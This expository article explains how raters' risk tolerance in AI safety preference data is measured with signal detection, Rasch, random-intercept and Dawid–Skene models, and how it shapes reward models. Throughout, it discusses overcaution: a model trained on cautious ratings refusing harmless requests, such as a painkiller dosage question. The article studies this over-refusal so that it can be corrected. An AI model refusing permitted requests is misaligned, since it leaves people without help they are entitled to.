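# Raters' risk tolerance in AI safety preference data: how it is measured, what it does to refusals, and how it can be corrected

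## How safety ratings train a model, and what a rater's risk tolerance is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgments of its answers. Raters, who may be people or other language models, read requests and candidate answers and record which answer is better or how harmful an answer is. Judgments about harm make up safety preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the judgments, and developers use its predictions to train the AI system.

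Raters differ in their risk tolerance, which is how much apparent harm they accept before they call something unsafe. This difference has little effect on ratings of clear cases, such as a request for a soup recipe or for a way to smuggle children across a border, because nearly everyone gives the same verdict. It matters more for borderline requests, where a model that has learned too much caution refuses requests from people who meant no harm.

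### From one request to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chat system how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day. Most people who ask this have a headache, and a few may be thinking of an overdose. The system generates two candidate answers. Answer A gives the daily limit, warns about liver damage and explains when to call a doctor. Answer B refuses and suggests asking a pharmacist.

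A rater can judge each text separately, which produces a harm rating. The simplest rating is "safe" or "unsafe". Finer scales leave a good deal to the rater's judgment. The scale in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) runs from 0 for completely unsafe to 5 for completely safe, with 3 covering both "minor safety concerns" and "generally acceptable content". In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had people rate requests from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more harm. They gave examples only for the two ends, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100, and told raters to place everything else by their own values. The painkiller question falls somewhere between those two examples.

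Alternatively, the rater sees answers A and B side by side and picks one. Developers mostly train on these pairwise choices and often keep ratings as supplementary information, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. They can also turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated answer to a request with a lower-rated one. The winner of a pair may still be a bad answer, because it only has to be better than the other one.

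The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Under this formula, the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. This penalty is small when the chosen answer already leads and large when it trails. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scale has no fixed zero and no point on it marks where "safe" ends. *From Approximation to Emergence*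 (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the formula a local approximation to a complex feedback process and warns against reading it as a claim that human values are a single number.

The formula also has no term for the rater. If ten people judge the painkiller pair and seven choose the refusal, B, the best-fitting scores put B ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. If two of those seven were replaced by more risk-tolerant people who chose the other answer, the split would be five to five and B would have no lead, even though the request and both answers had not changed.

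Many projects take a majority vote before training, because standard methods expect one label per item. A seven-to-three split is then recorded as a win for B, and the three dissenting choices are lost. On that pair alone, the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows, so only the rest of the training data and the limits of the model restrict that lead. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, object that such aggregation hides informative disagreement and can discard minority beliefs.

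In the last step, the chat system generates answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If refusals like B score higher than answers like A, the finished system will refuse more questions about painkillers. Refusing a harmless request is called an over-refusal.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) distinguished two kinds of refusal. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the system cannot help. A soft refusal might acknowledge the distress of someone asking about self-harm while still withholding methods. Their policy also listed boundary cases in which the system should comply, such as a request to classify a text about something harmful, which doesn't require producing any such text.

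### A rater's own view or a written policy

Raters can disagree because of the instructions they were given. Mu and colleagues observe that underspecified instructions can make raters rely on personal biases, and that a model trained on the results may become overly cautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some raters ranking replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, although nobody had told them to and the number would have been of no use to people elsewhere.

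Röttger and colleagues describe two legitimate ways to instruct raters. Descriptive instructions ask for the rater's own view and produce a dataset that works like a detailed survey of beliefs, which suits a researcher studying what people find harmful. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply one belief, set out in written guidelines, whether or not they share it, which suits a company that has decided what its system should refuse. Röttger and colleagues criticize datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because these datasets neither record a clear range of opinion nor apply any one standard consistently.

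They showed the contrast with a small experiment. Sixty raters, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. The table gives each group's agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

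| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the control group were given a prescriptive question and a short definition, but they agreed with each other no more than raters who were asked for their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed about, which suggests that the control group was applying personal views anyway. People who give raters a paragraph on "harmful content" may well be collecting opinions while believing that the raters are applying a policy.

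The experiment concerned hate speech on Twitter, and it may be harder to write clear rules for judging an AI's answer about medicine doses. High agreement also doesn't show that the shared standard is sensible, since 20 people who faithfully apply an overly strict policy will agree very well. Still, what a difference in risk tolerance means depends on whether the instructions are descriptive or prescriptive. A cautious rater's extra flags are part of what a descriptive survey is meant to record, but under prescriptive instructions they are departures from the policy or signs of a gap in it, and the project has reason to correct the ratings or the policy.

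### Threshold and discrimination

Two raters can disagree because one is more cautious, or because one is worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s and 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, separates these two causes. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a study of fairness methods at a large technology company, applies the theory to people who decide whether posts break a rule against bullying.

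In this theory, a rater who reads an item forms an impression of how harmful it is, on a continuous scale. Harmful items tend to produce stronger impressions than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater flags an item as unsafe when the impression exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written *d′* ("dee-prime"), measures how well the rater can tell the two groups apart, regardless of where the threshold lies. It is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in units of their common spread.

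Suppose perceived harm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless items and 2 for harmful ones. Discrimination is then 2. One rater's threshold is 0.5 and another's is 1.5.

| | Cautious rater | Tolerant rater |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful items flagged | 93% | 69% |
| Harmless items flagged | 31% | 7% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 2 | 2 |

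The cautious rater's threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful group, so 93% of that group lies above it, assuming a normal distribution. The threshold is also half a standard deviation above the centre of the harmless group, so 31% of that group lies above it. The other column is calculated in the same way.

An analyst works backwards, because only the flags are visible. Let *H* be the share of harmful items flagged, *F* the share of harmless items flagged, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into the matching position on the standard normal curve. Then

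$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad t = -z(F)$$

where *t* is the threshold measured from the centre of the harmless group. For the cautious rater *z*(0.93) is about 1.5 and *z*(0.31) about −0.5, which returns a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.5. The tolerant rater's figures give 0.5 and −1.5, hence 2 again and a threshold of 1.5.

If half the items are harmful, both raters are right 81% of the time, but the cautious one flags 62% of all items and the tolerant one flags 38%. A project that tracked only accuracy would miss this difference. If 80% of the items are harmful, the cautious rater is right 88% of the time and the tolerant one 74%, so the cautious rater looks more skilled but isn't. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies how a vision-language model judges damaged buildings, similarly points out that when a test set has many dangerous cases, flagging danger more readily can raise accuracy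 even if the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones stays the same or gets worse.

If the two raters form the same impression of every item, they disagree only on items between 0.5 and 1.5, which make up about 24% of each group. They agree on obviously benign and obviously dangerous items, so those items can't be used to tell the raters apart. Li and colleagues designed their dataset to focus on this region of disagreement, aiming to draw 64% of their requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

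The vocabulary of signal detection can mislead readers of safety research. Many authors measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups and call it the criterion, *c*, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does in a study of when language models act. A positive *c* is "conservative", meaning slow to report a signal, so when the signal is danger, a conservative observer is more likely to let danger pass. In *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a conservative bias is a tendency to endorse hazardous scenes as safe. The cautious rater above has a *c* of −0.5 and the tolerant rater has one of +0.5, so a parameter that rises with caution has the opposite sign to *c*.

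All of this requires a reference standard that sorts the items into harmful and harmless. For the bullying posts, the standard was the judgment of an expert in applying the written policy. Descriptive instructions provide no such authority, so an analyst has to build a substitute, for instance from the other raters' verdicts. The choice of standard affects the result, because an ordinary rater will look tolerant when compared with a strict one.

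### The costs a threshold implies

A threshold also carries an implicit judgment about which mistake is worse. Consider an item that lies exactly on it. A rater who keeps the expected cost of errors as low as possible must be indifferent at that point between flagging the item and letting it pass. Flagging does damage only if the item is harmless, and passing it does damage only if it is harmful. If *p* is the probability that an item on the threshold is harmful, then

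$$(1-p)\times \text{cost of a needless flag} = p \times \text{cost of a missed harm}$$

and the ratio of the second cost to the first, *k*, equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. Bayes' rule supplies *p* from the heights of the two bell curves at the threshold and from the share of all items that are harmful, φ. Substituting gives the formula in *Fairness On The Ground*:

$$k = \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\, e^{\,d'^2/2 \,-\, t d'}$$

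With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items the fraction is 1, and with a discrimination of 2 the rest is *e* raised to the power 2 − 2*t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives *e*, or 2.7, so the cautious rater acts as if a missed harm is 2.7 times as bad as a needless flag, and flags anything with more than a 27% chance of being harmful. A threshold of 1.5 gives 1/*e*, or 0.37, so the tolerant rater acts as if a needless flag is 2.7 times as bad as a missed harm, and flags only items with more than a 73% chance of being harmful.

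These ratios depend heavily on the mix of items. If only one item in ten is harmful, the fraction is 9 and the same thresholds imply ratios of about 24 and 3.3, so even the tolerant rater treats a missed harm as the worse error. The best threshold depends on both how bad each error is and how common the signal is (*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, 2020), so a rater with fixed values ought to shift it when the signal becomes more or less common. A rater who keeps the 2.7 ratio should move from 0.5 to 1.6 after learning that harm has become this rare. Two raters with the same values may therefore have different thresholds if they have rated different batches. A crossed design, in which every rater judges every item, removes the difference between batches, though raters may still hold different beliefs about how common harm is.

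Raters act as if they used this ratio, but none of them computes it, and a low threshold can come from a misread guideline as easily as from a strong aversion to missing harm. The model also assumes that items fall into two groups, each with a bell-shaped spread. *Fairness On The Ground* acknowledges that the model's estimates are wrong when posts fall into three groups: clear violations, clearly harmless posts and ambiguous posts. Safety data may have this third group too. Low discrimination is also hard to interpret, since the items may be difficult or the rater may be rushing.

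Risk tolerance has to be described differently for pairwise choices, because a rater who must pick A or B never has to call either one unsafe. Here it appears as a harm weight, which is how much the rater counts risk against helpfulness. A rater with a high harm weight may choose the refusal in the painkiller example while agreeing that the other answer is more useful.

### Seeing more harm or tolerating less of it

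Risk tolerance, as defined here, concerns apparent harm, and the same item may appear more harmful to one rater than to another. A third rater might see every item as one point worse than the other two do, so that harmless items centre on 1 and harmful ones on 3. With the tolerant rater's threshold of 1.5, this rater would flag 93% of harmful items and 31% of harmless ones. The cautious rater flags items at the same rates, but because of a lower threshold rather than because the items look more harmful.

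Safe-or-unsafe labels cannot separate how much harm a rater perceives from the threshold at which the rater calls something unsafe, however many labels are collected. The scale of perceived harm has no natural zero, and analysts place the harmless group at 0 by convention, so a shift in perception and an opposite shift in the threshold produce the same labels. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models the two stages with separate functions. The first converts an item's underlying severity into the severity that a particular rater perceives, and the second converts perceived severity into the probability of each score. An analyst observes only the score. Finer scales have the same problem, because a rater who gives the painkiller question 60 out of 100 may find it alarming or may simply use high numbers.

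Two raters can give the same safety judgment for different reasons. One may overestimate how often a dosage question precedes an overdose, while the other estimates correctly but objects to any risk. Both affect a reward model in the same way, because it learns from the recorded judgments. But changing those judgments takes facts for the first rater and a clearer policy on what risk to accept for the second.

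### Risk-taking as a personality trait

A rater's labelling threshold is also distinct from their willingness to take risks in their own life. Psychologists often measure that willingness with the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT. *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* (2021) describes how the scale covers ethical, financial, recreational, health and social risks, and asks both how willing people are to do something and how risky they think it is. DOSPERT therefore measures separately two things that a safety label combines. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the scale's designers divided it by area because they had found that people's risk-taking differs from one area to another. A rater's willingness to take financial or recreational risks may therefore reveal little about how they judge a stranger's question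 to a chatbot, where any harm would fall on somebody else.

No published safety dataset appears to measure both raters' everyday risk-taking and their safety ratings. The closest is Li and colleagues' dataset, in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests and completed questionnaires on their life values, moral concerns, empathy, intellect and imagination, and familiarity with AI. None of the questionnaires measured risk-taking, so it is still unknown whether people who gamble or climb also flag fewer requests.

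## Estimating one rater's caution from ratings and from choices

A rater who flags 60% of a batch may be cautious, or the batch may contain a lot of harmful material. The signal-detection formulas avoid this problem by starting from items already sorted into harmful and harmless, but most safety datasets aren't sorted this way. Analysts then have to use one table of ratings to estimate both how harmful each item appears to raters in general and how cautious each rater is.

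### The many-facet Rasch model

Essay marks also depend partly on who gives them, and researchers in educational testing often account for this with the many-facet Rasch model. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied the model to DICES, a public collection of chatbot conversations that a deliberately diverse pool of people rated for safety. They used five raters who had all judged the same 100 conversations. Each rater answered "no" (0), "unsure" (1) or "yes" (2) to six questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained misinformation.

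The model predicts the choice between neighbouring scores. In a form where higher scores mean more harm, it is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_q + c_j - \tau_k$$

The left-hand side is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives score *k* rather than the score just below it. The right-hand side has four terms:

- θ*ᵢ* is the apparent harm of item *i*, as the pool of raters sees it.
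- δ*_q* is the raters' general reluctance to answer yes to question *q*. In Niu and colleagues' data this was highest for misinformation, at 2.91 logits, and lowest for the overall safety question, at 0.50.
- *cⱼ* is the caution parameter of rater *j*. A higher value makes every higher score more likely, whatever the item.
- τ*ₖ* is the size of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Steps can differ, so going from "no" to "unsure" may take more apparent harm than going from "unsure" to "yes".

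Software searches for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Adding 1 to every rater's caution and subtracting 1 from every item's harm would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually fix the average caution at zero. A rater with a caution of 0 is therefore average for that pool. The same person would get a higher value in a more tolerant pool.

### From logits to flag rates

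With one question and only two answers, "safe" and "unsafe", the question and step terms merge into the item's harm, and the model becomes

$$P(\text{flag}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i + c_j)}}$$

The table applies this formula to three raters and three items.

| Item | Tolerant rater (*c* = −1) | Average rater (*c* = 0) | Cautious rater (*c* = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless (θ = −3) | 2% | 5% | 12% |
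| Borderline (θ = 0) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Probably harmful (θ = +3) | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The cautious and tolerant raters are two logits apart in every row, a gap of 46 percentage points on the borderline item but only 10 on each of the others. In a batch with equal numbers of all three kinds of item, the cautious rater would flag 61% and the tolerant rater 39%. In a batch of probably harmless items, they would flag 12% and 2%, and a manager looking at raw flag rates might conclude that they nearly agree. Niu and colleagues' five raters spanned 2.49 logits. Two raters that far apart, and equally far from the average, would flag a borderline item 78% and 22% of the time.

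### A random intercept for each rater

Many analysts fit nearly the same model as a logistic regression with random intercepts:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{flag}) = \mu + a_j + b_i$$

Here μ is the overall tendency to flag, *aⱼ* is the rater's caution and *bᵢ* is the item's apparent harm. "Random" means that the analyst assumes the raters' values come from a bell curve centred on zero, estimates its width from the data, and does the same for the items. This assumption pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. Suppose raters' caution has a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, and one rater's data alone give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6. The model's estimate is then about 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.6²), or 64%, of 1.5, which is roughly 0.96. This makes a project less likely to label someone extreme after twenty ratings, but it can also make new raters look more typical than they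 are.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such models to over 100,000 safety judgments by 252 raters, with 60 to 104 raters for each of 1,340 conversations. A model with only rater and conversation intercepts accounted for 59% of the variance in the underlying safety judgment. They used a probit link, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, so their coefficients are not in logits. Multiplying them by about 1.7 gives approximate logits.

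Another version let each rater respond more or less strongly to the severity levels that experts had assigned, which is close to letting discrimination vary as well as caution. This improved predictions slightly and raised the explained variance only from 55.0% to 55.2%. So using a single caution value per rater lost little accuracy across that dataset as a whole, although it could still describe particular raters badly.

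The definition of "unsafe" also affects what the intercept measures. Raters answered between 16 and 24 questions about each conversation, and one "unsafe" answer made the overall rating unsafe. If errors are independent, a rater who wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases on each of 20 questions would rate 18% of harmless conversations unsafe. At 3% per question, the rater would rate 46% unsafe. A small difference in caution on single questions can therefore look like a large difference in caution in the overall ratings.

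### When a "severe" rater is a tolerant one

The original Rasch equation subtracts a term called rater severity, where the version above adds caution. Subtracting severity suits essay marking, where high marks are good and severe markers give low ones. On a harm scale, it means that a "severe" rater rarely reports harm. The most severe rater listed by Niu and colleagues, at 1.66 logits, gave scores near zero throughout, and the most "lenient", at −0.83, was the most willing to give high scores. Expressed as caution, these values are −1.66 and +0.83.

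The direction of the scale matters too. If raters score safety instead of harm, with 5 for completely safe, a severe rater gives low scores and is therefore cautious. The direction is easy to lose track of. Homan and colleagues write in one passage that each step up in age group goes with 35% fewer safe ratings, but their discussion says the opposite, that younger raters are more likely to call conversations unsafe. A quick check is to compare the estimates with raw flag rates on items that everyone rated. If raters with higher estimates flag less, the parameter measures tolerance.

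### What one number per rater leaves out

Some raters keep to the middle of a scale and others use mostly its ends. Suppose two raters have the same average caution on a three-point scale from 0 to 2, but differ in their steps, the points where two adjacent scores are equally likely. The first rater's steps are at −2 and +2 logits, and the second's are at −0.2 and +0.2. For a borderline item, the first gives the middle score 79% of the time and the second 38%. For an item with an apparent harm of 1.5 logits, the first gives the top score 37% of the time and the second 76%. If the project counts only the top score as unsafe, the first rater will look tolerant because they favor the middle of the scale.

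Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give each rater a separate set of steps to capture this. They treat a large standard deviation among a rater's steps as a sign that the rater keeps to the middle of the scale, which matches the example, although another sentence in their paper describes the spacing the opposite way. When they applied the model to 15 people who had scored AI-written summaries on seven-point scales, one rater's steps were unusually widely spread. Many of the estimates came from small samples, so anyone acting on that pattern should first check the rater's actual scores.

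A scale can also work as if it had fewer points than its designers intended. In Niu and colleagues' data, "unsure" was not the most probable answer at any level of harm. The most probable answer changed directly from "no" to "yes", so the three-point scale worked much like a two-point one.

Caution may also depend on the subject. A nurse might accept detailed answers about drug doses but flag anything about weapons. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)*, a help page for Rasch software, lists versions of the model in which a rater's severity differs between questions, the steps differ between raters, or both. An analyst could similarly let a rater's severity differ between topics. This requires more data, because 100 raters with separate values for six topics need 600 caution estimates instead of 100.

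A rater might also be strict at only one point on the scale, such as the boundary between "minor concern" and "harmful", where a project decides what to block. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (2026) examined this local severity in simulations and in essay marks. Leaving it out of the model also biased the estimates of overall severity, so an analyst who wants only one number per rater may still need to model local severity.

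The most basic assumption is that all kinds of harm can be measured on one scale. The six questions in Niu and colleagues' study did not fit this assumption. One standard test suggested three factors, and a single-factor model fitted poorly. They also report an average correlation of −0.14 among the residuals after fitting the Rasch model, and suggest that raters saw some kinds of harm as inversely related. This correlation is weak evidence, since residuals from six questions tend to correlate at about −0.2 even when all six measure the same thing. The overall rating was also one of the six, and in DICES it is calculated from the others. The factor analysis still makes it doubtful that one caution value can cover bias, misinformation and political content.

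Raters can agree more when they score the parts of harm separately. *SciHazard* (2026) had experts rate dangerous scientific answers on how executable they were, how much new risk they added, and then how harmful they were overall. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.81 and 0.77 for the two parts and 0.57 for overall harm. Some of what looks like a difference in caution on an overall score may therefore come from experts combining the parts differently. The experts spent almost an hour and a half on each sample, far longer than most projects could manage.

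### Two error rates per rater: the Dawid–Skene model

An analyst can also assume that each item is either truly harmful or harmless, rather than placing items on a line, and estimate how often a rater misjudges each kind. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed this model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where nobody knew the true answers.

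With two categories, harmful and harmless, the calculation can start by provisionally labeling each item by majority vote. It then finds what share of the items labeled harmful each rater flagged, and what share of those labeled harmless. Applying Bayes' rule to those rates gives a new probability that each item is harmful, with more weight on the more accurate raters. These two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

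*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a worked example about word meanings that applies directly to safety. Suppose that 20% of items are harmful and that three raters have the following rates.

| Rater | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | This item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

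The majority, raters 1 and 2, rate the item unsafe, while rater 3 rates it safe. With a 20% starting chance of harm, the probability that the item is harmful and gets these ratings is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Given these ratings, the item has only an 11% chance of being harmful. Raters 1 and 2 often flag harmless items, but rater 3 seldom misses a harmful one, so rater 3's "safe" is stronger evidence than the two "unsafe" ratings.

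These rates are the *H* and *F* of signal detection, so they also yield a threshold and a discrimination value. Raters 1 and 2 discriminate about equally well (0.93 and 0.91), but rater 1 has the lower threshold (0.25 against 0.52). Passonneau and Carpenter stress that a biased rater can still be very informative, because the model adjusts for the bias. A rater who flags 90% of harmful items and 90% of harmless ones adds no information, so the model in effect gives that person's ratings no weight.

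The model does not account for items that are hard to judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, a model that gives each item a difficulty and each rater one ability score. GLAD is of little use for measuring caution because it assumes that a rater's errors are symmetric, so it cannot distinguish raters who over-flag from those who under-flag.

Caution is harder to deal with when most raters share it. If nine raters out of ten have a low threshold, the Dawid–Skene model will tend to classify borderline items as the nine did and estimate that the tenth misses harm. Under descriptive instructions, those items may not have a true category at all.

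### Measuring responsiveness without a shared scale

Both kinds of model make raters comparable by assuming that all raters respond to the same quantity. Mishra and colleagues object that this treats real differences in how people perceive harm as misfit or leftover error. They instead measure responsiveness, which is how well a rater's scores follow the severity recorded by a reference standard. Their method makes no assumption about the shape of a rater's response.

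One version of the reference uses yes-or-no verdicts from trained raters who follow written guidelines. The other uses crowd scores, leaving out the rater or group under study so that nobody is compared with their own answers. Crowd scores run from 0 to 4, so this version needs a cut-off. The results from cut-offs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are averaged.

Monotonic precision area tests whether each higher score signals more harm. For every score *s*, let precision(*s*) be the share of items with that score that the reference calls harmful. Then

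$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Big[\text{precision}(s) - \max_{0\le j\le i}\text{precision}(j)\Big]$$

adds up how far precision at *s* exceeds the highest levels reached at lower scores. Any drop counts against the rater. The metric is the area under *Y*, divided by the largest possible area, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Negative results become 0. If precision rises through 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the values of *Y* are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.9, and the metric is 3.6/6 = 0.60. If precision is 10%, then 40% at each of the scores 1, 2 and 3, and finally 80%, the metric falls to 0.47, because the three middle scores don't separate degrees of harm.

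Weighted recall area measures discrimination:

$$\sum_s P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{harmless}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{harmful})$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Ties add nothing to it, so a rater who gives most items the same score gets a low value. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two metrics, which is low if either metric is low.

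Neither metric measures a rater's caution directly. In simulations with 30 crowd raters and 1,000 items, Mishra and colleagues lowered a proportion of the scores of 2 or more, as a more tolerant group might. Monotonic precision area hardly changed, but weighted recall area fell markedly because harmful and harmless items received the same score more often. A low weighted recall area can therefore result from tolerance as well as from poor discrimination. When simulated raters instead gave 0 to everything except very severe items, and gave those random scores above 0, monotonic precision area fell sharply but weighted recall area did not.

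They then applied the metrics to two public datasets. The first contains AI-generated images and the requests that produced them. Five trained raters rated each image, as did a crowd balanced across 30 combinations of gender (two groups), ethnicity (five) and age (three). The second contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. For the comments, they grouped raters by age, sexuality and the importance of religion to them, and used only the crowd reference.

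For the images, the ranking of groups depended on the reference:

| Reference standard | Lowest monotonic precision area | Weighted recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Trained raters with guidelines | Latinx and East Asian groups | Those groups similar to others |
| The rest of the crowd | Black groups | Black groups also lowest |

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment misses harms that Black raters perceive, while the experts' guidelines may cover them. The data fit that explanation but do not test it. Still, a company that checked raters only against the crowd could mistake Black raters' different view of harm for poor work.

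In the comment data, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision area, and raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Measured against the guidelines, crowd raters followed severity less closely for bias than for sexual or violent images. White raters' monotonic precision area, for example, was 0.45 for sexual images, 0.31 for violent images and 0.21 for bias.

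These results are for groups, and a group's score is the one its members gave most often. Thirty-five people rated one image reproduced in the paper, so a combined group's score for it would usually come from one or two people. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups and recommend looking at the disputed items instead. For estimating one person's caution, the metrics work best alongside a Rasch or random-intercept model, to check whether that person's scores follow the reference at all.

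### Why choices between two answers need another model

Pairwise choices involve no threshold, a difference from ratings that *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) builds into a model covering both kinds of judgment. Suppose that a rater sees answer A as having quality *q_A* and takes off a personal amount *s* for general strictness. The same rater takes *s* off answer B, and the difference is

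$$(q_A - s) - (q_B - s) = q_A - q_B$$

A rater's strictness disappears in paired comparisons, which is partly why exam researchers use them. Bramley (2007) explains in *Paired Comparison Methods* that only each judge's view of which script is better matters, not how good the judge thinks the scripts are in absolute terms. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, reports a similar contrast. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. When raters chose between two items instead, their rankings agreed more closely.

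The cancellation works only if strictness affects both answers equally. A cautious rater takes more off the riskier answer, and this extra deduction survives in the choice. For a request where one answer complies and the other refuses, a simple model is

$$P(\text{comply preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta\text{helpfulness} - \lambda_j\,\Delta\text{risk})$$

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), each Δ is the complying answer's value minus the refusal's, and λ*ⱼ* is the rater's harm weight. A rater with λ = 2 will give up two units of helpfulness to avoid one unit of risk. The table shows how often two raters would choose the complying answer.

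| Complying answer compared with refusal | Δhelpfulness | Δrisk | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful and riskier | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| More helpful, equally risky | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| More helpful and safer | 2 | −1 | 95% | 99% |

Only the first kind of pair separates the raters in practice. When the answers are equally risky, λ drops out of the formula, and when the more helpful answer is also the safer one, nearly everyone chooses it. If the true value of λ is 2 and the differences in helpfulness and risk are already known, 100 pairs like the first row give a standard error of 0.2 for λ, compared with about 0.75 for 100 pairs like the last row. Even a large preference dataset may therefore be almost no use for estimating its raters' caution if it contains few pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the riskier one.

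One way to obtain the two differences is to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, as *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) does. The harm weight is then relative to those scores. Like a threshold, it cannot show whether a rater sees more risk or tolerates less of it.

Careless answers can also produce a plausible harm weight. A rater who chooses at random within pairs like those in the first row will prefer compliance half the time, giving λ = 2 under the formula. To detect this, a project needs pairs with different ratios of helpfulness to risk, as well as some where one answer is both more helpful and less risky. An analyst can then estimate separate helpfulness and risk coefficients for each rater and divide the risk coefficient by the helpfulness coefficient to get λ. If the rater is choosing at random, both coefficients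 will be close to zero.

No published study appears to have estimated λ for individual safety raters, but the method has been used elsewhere. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much that person cared about different features. The closest work on language models is *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), which describes each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features learned from everyone's choices. If those features were helpfulness and risk, the weighted sum would be the harm-weight formula, but the learned features have no such labels.

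Rater parameters in other pairwise models have different meanings. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a model that mixes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with its reverse. The mixing weight represents the rater's competence, and a weight of one half means random answers. A rater who keeps choosing refusals on conflict pairs where most people choose the other response would get a low competence score under such a model, even if those choices were entirely consistent.

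### What the data must contain

All of these methods require data that links each rating to the rater who gave it. Anonymous rater IDs are enough, but a file that stores only majority votes does not work.

Raters must also overlap in the items they judge. Suppose one team judges only medical requests and flags 60%, while another judges only cybersecurity requests and flags 40%. Either greater caution in the first team or more harmful medical requests could explain the difference. More ratings within each team won't settle which, because raising the first team's caution by one logit and lowering the harm of all its items by one logit leaves every probability the same. A random-intercept model will still produce estimates, because it assumes that all the items come from one distribution. That assumption is reasonable if the project assigned items at random, but misleading if it divided them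 by subject.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per item and point out that this alone does not connect separate teams. A crossed design, in which every rater judges every item, solves the problem completely but costs the most. A cheaper solution is to mix anchor items, which every rater judges, into the ordinary batches. Most anchors should be borderline, with a few clear cases to catch raters who aren't reading.

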